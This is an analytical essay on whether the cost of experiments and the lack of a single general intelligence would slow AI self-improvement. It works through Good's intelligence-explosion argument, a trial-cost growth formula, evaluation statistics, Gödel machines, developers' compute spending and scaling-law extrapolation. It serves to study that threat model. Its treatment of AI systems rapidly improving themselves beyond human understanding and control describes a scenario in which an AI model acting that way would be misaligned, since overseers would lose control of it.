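# Trial-and-error costs, general intelligence and the speed of AI self-improvement

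## The intelligence explosion argument and two objections to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems helping to design better AI systems, which then help to design even better ones. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to surpass people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writings on the subject, traces the idea of an explosion to a 1959 text by the British statistician I. J. Good. Most later discussion starts from Good's best-known version, published in 1965.

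*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the share of its approved code that AI systems write, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think an intelligence explosion is possible on the evidence so far, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed.

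Critics have raised two fundamental objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The first is that developers can find a better system only through trials. A trial is one test of a candidate design, from building or training it to measuring the result. Trials take computing power ("compute"), money and time, however clever the designer is. The second objection is that there is no general intelligence to improve, only abilities specific to particular domains. The two objections are connected because the less an ability carries over between domains, the more domains need their own trials.

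### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest takes him a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
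3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines, as better designers, could design better machines again, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence would grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state line 4. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describing a sequence in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

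The conclusion follows only if more intelligence is enough to produce better designs. Line 3 treats design as something a machine does by thinking, but engineers also build versions of a thing and test how well they work, as Good knew. He wrote that the choice of parameters for the first ultraintelligent machine, which people would build, would depend on "the usual scientific method of successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". He declined to guess about the later ones, which machines would design, so his paper leaves open how much experiment they would need. He also expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, perhaps a hundred billion dollars to simulate every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each. But he treats cost only as an obstacle to building the first machine and doesn't consider it when reasoning about what that machine would do next.

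The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that increasing it improves performance on every task. This assumption is easy to miss because Good defines the machine as superior at everything. A machine that far surpassed people at designing AI systems but was mediocre at diplomacy or medicine could still start the cycle in lines 3 and 4, which requires only skill at design. But human intelligence in general would fall behind, as line 5 claims, only if gains in design skill also improved the machine's other abilities.

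In one remark in the paper, Good combines both assumptions, that ordinary and extraordinary minds lie on a single scale and that a modest increase in resources moves a machine far up it. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for this estimate.

### Who has pressed the objections

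The trial-and-error objection applies to line 3. A more intelligent designer may propose better candidates, but still has to test which of them work, and intelligence does not supply the resources for those tests. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, made an early, related objection. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as arguing that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time, and that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially. Hawkins was thinking more of training a single machine than of choosing among many candidate designs. More recently, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks in AI research.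 If capable AI researchers and experimental compute are strong complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then better AI systems alone will speed up research less and less.

The objection from separate abilities is that "intelligence" is a name for many capacities, each of which needs its own work. The economist Robin Hanson, also quoted in the LessWrong collection, argued that it is very hard to improve many diverse capacities at once, because useful theories usually cover a narrow range of abilities. He compared minds to cities, which are vast structures of interdependent parts and improve best by gradual change. The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun go further and deny that general intelligence exists. Chollet also doubts the feedback process, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists him among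 the critics who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human understanding and control.

Hawkins made both objections. He held that intelligent machines, like people, will need training in particular domains of expertise, and that this takes time.

### How developers build a model

How much trial-and-error costs matter to the argument depends on how AI research works. The current AI models at issue are very large neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions or more of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the network performs well on its training data.

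Work on a new model starts with ideas for changing the structure of the network, the choice of data or the training procedure. Researchers test an idea by training one small model with the change and one without it, then use the difference to predict how the change would affect a large model. This saves a great deal of compute when the prediction is correct. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but that they may learn little about what works at the largest scales from experiments that use little compute.

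When enough changes look promising, the developer commits to a design and carries out a large training run, which can take three months or more. Further training usually follows. In mathematics and programming, for instance, the model attempts problems and learns from whether its attempts succeed. The developer then evaluates the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and in actual use. The results help the developer decide what to try in the next model.

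Final training runs take a small part of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI made these estimates from outside the company, by combining reports on OpenAI's total compute expenses with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. Not all of the remaining 90 per cent is experimental compute, meaning computing power spent on trials, since it includes the generation of training data. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern at other AI companies. It also estimates OpenAI's compute commitments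 for 2026 at around $50 billion, roughly triple its budget for 2025.

Running AI systems that do research is another use of compute that has grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work grew a hundredfold in six months. They found almost no data on how large that share is at any company. The share matters for the argument because the AI systems doing research and the experiments they run use the same chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose which of the two gets more compute.

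### Terms for measuring progress

Better models come partly from more compute and partly from better use of it. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second part. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method needs half the compute to train an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training time needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues put the longer-run rate for image recognition at about threefold a year and cite a newer estimate, across many benchmarks, of about sixfold. They attribute the gains mostly to many incremental changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs. Someone had to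 find each of those changes and check that it worked.

Capability is harder to measure. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks. The method estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A single score is informative only to the extent that abilities rise together, which is disputed in the objection from separate abilities.

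Economists use elasticities to describe how strongly an output depends on an input. An elasticity is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one per cent and other inputs stay fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate at which a laboratory finds improvements has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to experimental compute. Then one per cent more compute raises the rate by half a per cent, and if the elasticity stays constant, doubling the compute multiplies the rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

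The term "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything people have ever built, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it broadly, including for cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful here because it leaves the outcome open. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more.

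Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition: the growth rate of AI capabilities must rise while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. A capability measure that doubles every year is growing exponentially but is not accelerating in this sense, because its doubling time stays the same.

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it strictly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. No physical process does that, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier point, possibly after capability has risen enormously.

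### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

Having AI systems do all of AI research would not guarantee runaway progress. It would remove the dependence on human researchers, but the next improvement could still be hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues single out Good's use of "unquestionably" as an example of mistakenly treating an intelligence explosion as certain.

Suppose, as a toy example, that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, that each generation does research twice as fast as the one before, and that the first generation takes twelve months to produce its successor. If each new step requires three times as much research as the last, the second step takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Progress slows down even though no humans are involved and every generation is better than its predecessor. If each step requires only one and a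 half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third 6.75. Progress then accelerates so quickly that infinitely many generations would fit into four years (12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 48 months), which is an explosion in the strict sense.

That last result is suspect because it requires generations that take a week, then an hour, then a second. Ord argues more generally that growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. As long as each new generation needs a three-month training run, the loop can't take less than three months.

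Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they name four frictions that could hold it back: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Trials contribute to at least two of these, since experiments use compute and training runs take months.

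## Why better designs must be tested, and how testing ties progress to resources

AI researchers propose a change to a neural network, test it, and then keep it or drop it. They have to test it because no theory reliably predicts how a change will affect the trained model. Engineers do have such a theory for bridges, so they can calculate whether a design will carry a given load. But a researcher who changes a network's structure, or adds more computer code to its training data, can't calculate how well the trained model will reason or write, because that depends on how billions of parameters adjust to one another during training.

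The trial-cost argument builds on this practice:

1. Designers can't reliably deduce what a change will do to a trained model.
2. So a designer, human or machine, has to find out by trial.
3. Each trial uses compute and time, and many candidates fail.
4. So the rate of improvement depends on the resources available for trials as well as on the designer's skill.

### Blind variation and selective retention

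In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a very general version of steps 1 and 2, in which all gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". Variants arise without foresight about which will work, and a selection process keeps those that do. Campbell meant this to cover biological evolution, animal learning, creative thought and science. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes his reasoning that new knowledge requires going beyond existing knowledge, which involves "fumbling in the dark".

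The psychologist Dean Simonton, who did much to develop the theory, once equated "blind" with "random", but in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) he acknowledged that this was a mistake. He now measures blindness by how much a person knows beforehand about an idea's usefulness, on a scale from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (full expertise), with an educated guess at about 0.5. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula is at 1 and needs no trial, while an engineer with a hunch about a new training method is somewhere in the middle and has to test it.

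The theory is appealing partly because of how it defines its terms. In Simonton's formula, an idea scores zero for creativity if its creator fully knew beforehand how useful it would be, so creative ideas are partly blind by definition. Cziko raises a similar worry about Campbell's claim that new knowledge involves fumbling "of necessity". He also describes processes that reach a good fit without choosing among variants. One is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which uses the network's errors to calculate how to adjust each parameter. But he notes that it can get stuck at a poor solution and may need new random starting values or a different network structure to escape. Developers have no similar calculation for most decisions about structure and data, so they still have to compare alternatives.

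The theory remains disputed. Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch an artist makes changes how the artist judges the next one, so the sketches are not a batch of variants to select from. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) make a milder claim, that some form of variation and selection is "in general" the best explanation of how systems come to fit their circumstances. This claim is enough for the trial-cost argument, which concerns only AI design, not all knowledge.

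Campbell's theory gives less support to the idea that trials must use a lot of resources. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he thought evolution had produced many shortcuts that replace difficult or dangerous trials with easier or safer ones. A bat's echolocation finds obstacles without collisions, and memory lets an animal try out an action in thought. Campbell believed these shortcuts came from earlier trials and also work by variation and selection. A small-scale experiment in AI research is a shortcut of this kind, since it still uses resources but perhaps far fewer than the trial it replaces.

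### Whether directed search repays its cost

The blogger Alexander Kruel applied a similar idea to the intelligence explosion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted by November 2011. He granted that intelligence has advantages over evolution. It can pursue a goal, think ahead, run experiments, copy other people's solutions, and reach designs that evolution can't, since evolution requires every intermediate step to be an improvement. But he asked for evidence that directed experiment outperforms evolutionary discovery by enough, relative to the resources it uses, to drive an explosion.

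Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reveals more, but the next discovery may lie farther away. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance between discoveries, and he saw no reason to assume it would. He also suspected that the most important discoveries, those that nobody knows to look for, depend largely on luck.

Kruel's examples are weaker than his question. He argued that aircraft have never clearly surpassed birds and insects, since an eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and is far more manoeuvrable than a Boeing 747. Commenters replied that physics makes small things stronger for their weight, whoever designed them, and that trains and cars outrun every animal. Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter pointed out that programs have since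 done so. But chess is well suited to learning by trial and error, because a program can play against itself and the rules determine who has won, so each trial takes very few resources.

Other commenters said that innovation increases with the number of scientists and the time they have to think, which suggests it isn't mostly luck. One commenter replied that some universities now have more scientists than they had at any time in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as important as Maxwell's equations haven't become common.

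An intelligence explosion requires each increase in ability to be enough to bring about the next. Evolution took many millions of years to produce flight and engineers took far less, but that compares only two fixed levels of ability. Even a huge advantage over evolution therefore wouldn't settle whether an explosion would happen.

### A formula for the cost of trials

A simple formula makes the argument easier to examine. It is an illustration and not a law that anyone has measured:

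growth rate = B × p × g / c

B is the number of GPU-hours a laboratory can use for trials each month, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Each trial uses c GPU-hours, p is the share of trials that succeed, and g is the gain in capability from each success. If B is 1,000,000 and c is 10,000, the laboratory can run 100 trials a month. If p is one in twenty and g is 1 per cent, five trials succeed and capability grows by about 5 per cent a month.

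Now suppose a far more intelligent designer takes over and proposes only changes that work. The share of successes, p, rises from 1/20 to 1, so the laboratory finds 100 improvements a month instead of five, a 20-fold increase. If the improvements compound, capability doubles about every three weeks instead of every fourteen months. A better choice of trials cannot raise the number of successes further. Once p reaches 1, the doubling time stays the same however intelligent the designer becomes, unless one of the other quantities changes.

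The other quantities would probably change. A better designer might find improvements worth 3 per cent each instead of 1, and the formula puts no upper limit on g. It might also devise a test that gives the same result using 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 10,000. Together these two changes would raise the growth rate thirtyfold, even if 19 out of 20 trials still failed. The budget might also grow if better systems earn more money or attract more investment.

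The formula also makes less sense for a designer who is always right, because a designer with good reason to know this would stop testing. The factor of 20 applies to a designer who chooses well but still has to check. The formula therefore sets a firm limit only on the benefit of choosing better among similar trials, not on the benefit of intelligence as a whole.

### When improvement gets harder

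The formula also treats p, g and c as constants, although easy improvements may run out. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examined what rising difficulty would do to an intelligence explosion. He started from an equation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

dI/dt = O / R

I stands for intelligence, so dI/dt is the speed at which it increases. O is "optimization power", the effort put into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. In the laboratory example, effort corresponds roughly to the trial budget. Resistance corresponds to the compute needed for each successful 1 per cent improvement, which is 200,000 GPU-hours.

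Suppose the system contributes to its own improvement, so that effort rises linearly with intelligence. If resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall counts that as an intelligence explosion, although it isn't self-sustaining acceleration. If resistance also rises linearly with intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel out and intelligence grows by a fixed amount in each period. If that amount is two points a month, a system grows by 2 per cent a month at 100 points but by only 0.2 per cent at 1,000 points.

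Benthall expects resistance to rise mainly because a system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each of the rest. He called this "not a decisive argument", and the equation can't make it decisive. If resistance rises more slowly than intelligence, the system still gains more points each month than the month before. Only measurements of actual research could show how quickly resistance rises.

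He then tried to show that resistance is high for one central ability, prediction. He considered an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs and updates them correctly as data arrive, and listed four ways in which it could predict better:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
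- It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

The last item is close to the trial-cost argument, since a trial is a way of getting data about a design. But Benthall doesn't estimate how far present systems are from the limits on accuracy and speed, so the limits are little help in predicting the near future. If present systems are far from both limits, progress could be very rapid before either one slowed it.

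### Small gains cost more to detect

A trial may not give a clear result. If model A answers 51 per cent of a set of questions correctly and model B answers 50 per cent, A may be better, or the questions may have happened to suit it.

Statisticians plan for this by fixing two error rates. A 5 per cent significance level means that, if two models are equally good, the test will wrongly find a difference 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that, if a difference of the expected size exists, the test will find it 80 per cent of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions required. When each model answers its own independent set of questions, the formula becomes:

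n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / d²

In this formula, a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, d is their difference, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates. When both accuracies are near 50 per cent, the part in brackets is about 0.5, so detecting a one-point difference (d = 0.01) takes about 39,200 questions for each model. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many, about 157,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Chance has less effect when accuracies are near 90 per cent, and detecting a one-point difference then takes about 14,100.

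Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. At accuracies near 50 per cent, it can reliably separate two independently tested models only if their scores differ by at least about 15 points. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions and can detect a gap of about 1.8 points.

Such errors would slow the laboratory in the earlier example. Suppose its 100 trials include five real improvements and 95 changes that make no difference, and that its tests have the error rates above. It would detect about four of the five improvements. It would also adopt two or three useless changes that looked good by chance, and these would make up more than a third of the changes it kept. Growth would fall from about 5 to about 4 per cent a month.

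Further progress could make the problem worse if the remaining improvements are smaller. In the extreme case where repeated measurement accounts for the whole cost of a trial, halving the gain from each success quadruples the cost of detecting it and cuts the growth rate to an eighth. The effect is often milder because having a model answer questions usually costs little compared with training it. But two training runs of the same design with different random starting values produce slightly different models, and averaging out that variation requires more training runs, which are expensive.

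Researchers can compare two models with many fewer questions by using a paired test, which gives both models the same questions and compares their answers one by one. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and pairing prevents differences in difficulty from obscuring the difference between the models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions. Across 40 comparisons between models, Kotawala found that paired tests needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. In the example above, that would reduce 39,200 questions to about 18,200. Detecting a half-point difference would still take four times as many questions as detecting a one-point difference.

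Chance also affects the answers, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons this variation usually causes more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question helps. In an example from Miller, averaging four answers per question halves the variance (the average squared error) of a model's score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

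Published comparisons often ignore these problems. Kotawala examined the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard and found that the benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbours at the usual error rates. Ten questions about one passage of text give less information than ten unrelated ones, and grouping the questions by subject to account for such overlap raised the number of unresolved gaps to six. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in another public comparison were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations underestimate their margin of error by 40 to 60 per cent. These results concern public tests of finished models. A developer's internal trials may be more careful,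 but the same statistical limits apply to them.

### Trials that have to wait for other trials

The laboratory formula assumes that money is the only limit on the number of trials in a month. Time can also be a limit if researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next. If each trial takes a week and has to wait for the previous one, the laboratory completes about four a month, even if it could pay for 100. At one success in twenty, it finds an improvement about every twenty weeks. A larger budget doesn't help unless it makes each trial faster.

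Two of Cziko's examples show when it is worth waiting for the result of one trial before starting the next. A thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card learns from a failure only that one code is wrong. He may need 10,000 attempts, and accomplices with copies of the card could share them out without losing anything. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser can use each result to choose the next amount to try, because yields rise up to some amount and then fall.

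Suppose the farmer considers a thousand possible amounts and can measure yields exactly. A search that uses each result to choose the next amount needs about fifteen trials, which take fifteen years with one harvest a year. Testing all thousand amounts at once on separate plots takes one season but about 67 times as many trials. An intelligent designer can often save trials by using earlier results, but having to wait for those results makes progress more dependent on time. AI developers face the same trade-off whenever the best next experiment depends on the result of a training run that hasn't finished.

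### Proofs instead of trials

A designer who could prove that a change was an improvement wouldn't need to test it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system based on this principle. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the goal it should maximise. It then searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite immediately would serve the goal better than leaving the code as it is, and makes the rewrite when it finds one.

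The unchanged program could keep searching and find something better later, so a proof that an immediate rewrite is preferable to leaving the code alone takes those later possibilities into account. Schmidhuber showed that each rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The proofs are difficult to get. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber adds that, in practice, a machine with finite time and memory can't benefit from an improvement unless it can find the proof within those resources.

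For neural networks, the axioms themselves are a problem. To prove that a new training method will make a model better at medical questions, the machine would need a formal description of medicine, of the questions people ask and of what counts as a good answer, which nobody has. Even with such a description, the machine would have to derive the result of a long training process, which might take more computation than the training itself. Proofs are more practical when a change only makes a calculation faster and leaves its output the same. For most changes meant to make a model more capable, nobody is close to a proof.

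The Gödel machine replaces experiments on designs with a search for proofs. This search also uses compute, because it systematically tests programs that generate proofs. Engineers constantly adopt changes based on tests alone. This counts against Schmidhuber's suggestion that requiring proof is no great loss because people can't do much with an improvement that hasn't been proven useful. The later Darwin Gödel Machine likewise relies on tests and doesn't require proof.

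### The case against experiments as the main limit

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Goertzel and Loosemore (2011) accept that a self-improving system would have to run experiments, and that some experiments can't be split into parts and run in parallel. But they argue that a more intelligent system can often find a faster experiment. For example, a system that seems to need to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might get the same information from a clever test on a much smaller scale. In the laboratory formula, this would lower c and also reduce the waiting time.

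Goertzel and Loosemore support the reply by arguing that experiments are unlikely to have reached their maximum speed already. Research laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. If the supply of scientists limits research today, it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also just reached their top speed. Twice as many scientists would surely find some faster ways to experiment. Goertzel and Loosemore conclude that experiments can still get faster before they reach a limit, and they doubt that this limit would stop a system from going from human-level intelligence to a thousand times that level.

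The coincidence argument is good evidence that experiments could be faster than they are, but it doesn't support the factor of a thousand. If scientists are the scarcest input today, adding many more of them will raise output until something else becomes scarcer, and experiments are an obvious candidate. The argument doesn't show whether that happens after research effort doubles or after it grows a thousandfold. Goertzel and Loosemore admit that they have no solid basis for estimating where the limit lies, and when they describe a thousand years of science in one year, they explicitly assume that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor.

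Their description of laboratories also dates from 2011 and covers science in general. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on research compute, so experiments are a significant cost for them. However, much of AI research takes place entirely on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for physical processes such as crystal growth, and they may be able to make a test cheaper just by using a smaller model.

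## What experiments cost AI developers, and when small ones can replace large ones

Most estimates of what AI companies spend on experiments come from subtracting the cost of final training runs from total spending on research and development compute, and both numbers are uncertain.

### What developers spend on experiments

Epoch AI's estimate of a $5 billion total for OpenAI is based on press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was one year's share of a two-year cost, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Assuming three years would have made the total $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections.

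The cost of the final runs is just as uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends nearly $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere holds across this range. The remainder includes models that OpenAI trained but never released.

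In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the method to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their totals are more certain than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because companies pay for research months before a release. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars, using assumed chip prices and chip efficiency.

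MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share spent on final runs from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent. If anything, 12.2 per cent is too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the cost of the research behind Hailuo from the company's total.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports direct measurements of the chip time that went into Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its "development" category covers searches for good training settings, failed runs, experiments with data mixtures, and ablations, which are tests that remove one component to see how much it contributes. The paper counts the generation of artificial data separately, so its figure comes closer than the others to the chip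 time used by trials alone.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share in final runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

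The shares are fairly similar for developers of such different sizes. The three companies' figures are shares of spending, though, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because experiments more often leave chips idle while researchers wait for results, fix errors or restart failed jobs.

Development's share of the chip time for Olmo 3 varied by stage. It was 68.5 per cent in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It was more than 90 per cent in every later stage, reaching 97.5 per cent in the one that included choosing the data mixture. The final runs in those later stages are short, but each needs its own choices of data and settings. Development took only about half of the compute for an earlier family of models, which was built mostly by pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the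 rise to the added stages and expect it to continue. They also think automated systems for refining training methods could add to the cost of experiments.

None of this proves that experiments hold back progress. Companies buy experiments as long as they are worth the price, so a large share of spending shows only that experiments are useful and expensive. Compute figures also leave out the cost of people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. How much faster research would go with better ideas and the same chips depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

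Developers that copy what another company has already found to work should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this prediction but Z.ai's share doesn't, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Both followers still spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs, so copying didn't come close to eliminating that spending.

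OpenAI's July 2026 statement indicates that the division of compute has also changed since 2024. If the share of research compute going to internal coding inference (running finished models to write code for the company's own research) grew 100-fold, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could, for example, have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI companies still spend less on such inference than on experiments or staff.

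### Predicting a large run from small ones

The final pretraining run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. The final experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several model designs in three days on eight older chips, or at most 576 GPU-hours. If small runs like these always predicted the results of large ones, each trial would need only a tiny fraction of the compute used in a final run.

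Researchers make such predictions with scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues used this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A and α depend on the design, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

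They compared the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type that was common before 2017. None of the models had more than about 29 million parameters. With E set at 1.9, the fitted values were A = 74.9 and α = 0.089 for an early version of the Transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM.

We can extrapolate from these numbers. At 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer's loss is 74.9 × (10^16)^(−0.089), or about 2.82, above the floor of 1.9. Solving the LSTM's formula for the same loss gives 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about 14 times as much compute.

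Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute budget of a leading model in 2023. At that budget, the same calculation puts the Transformer's loss only 0.81 above the floor, and the LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, or 1,400 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues get about 1,300, and rounding in the published exponents can explain the difference.

The extrapolation covers more than a millionfold increase in compute, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result, even though the fits look very precise, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result would change if the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their central estimate for the combined gain from all the improvements they studied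 is 3,360-fold. With the altered exponents, it ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

Whether an error of this size matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between an LSTM and a Transformer would make the right choice anywhere in that range. But most changes make far less than a tenfold difference, and extrapolating that far would be useless for judging them. Developers can reduce the error by running a few medium-sized trials before the large one, though this costs more.

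Extrapolation can also replace trials that nobody could run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model when text is limited but compute is not. They found that, with much stronger safeguards against memorising the data than usual, loss fell along a simple curve as they added parameters. This let them judge a training method by the loss that its curve approaches for an infinitely large model.

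### Finding good settings and stopping early

Researchers can reject a good design because they trained it with bad hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't choose by itself. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. The best learning rate depends on the model's size, and searching for it on a large model would require many expensive runs. Developers therefore search on small models and transfer the result to larger ones.

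For each design they tested, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes with eight learning rates each, using only 5 per cent of the standard amount of training text. At each size, they fitted a curve through the eight results to estimate the best rate. They then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size and used it to set the rate for all their full-length runs. Together, the eight short runs at each size used 40 per cent as much text as one standard run, so the whole search took less computing than training each model once at full length.

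This saving depends on the pattern continuing at larger sizes and in longer runs. The right settings can also be hard to find. Researchers long thought that a simple training method called SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam, but a later study found only a very small difference once SGD had the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might also do better after an extensive search for settings at every size, but such a search would soon become too expensive.

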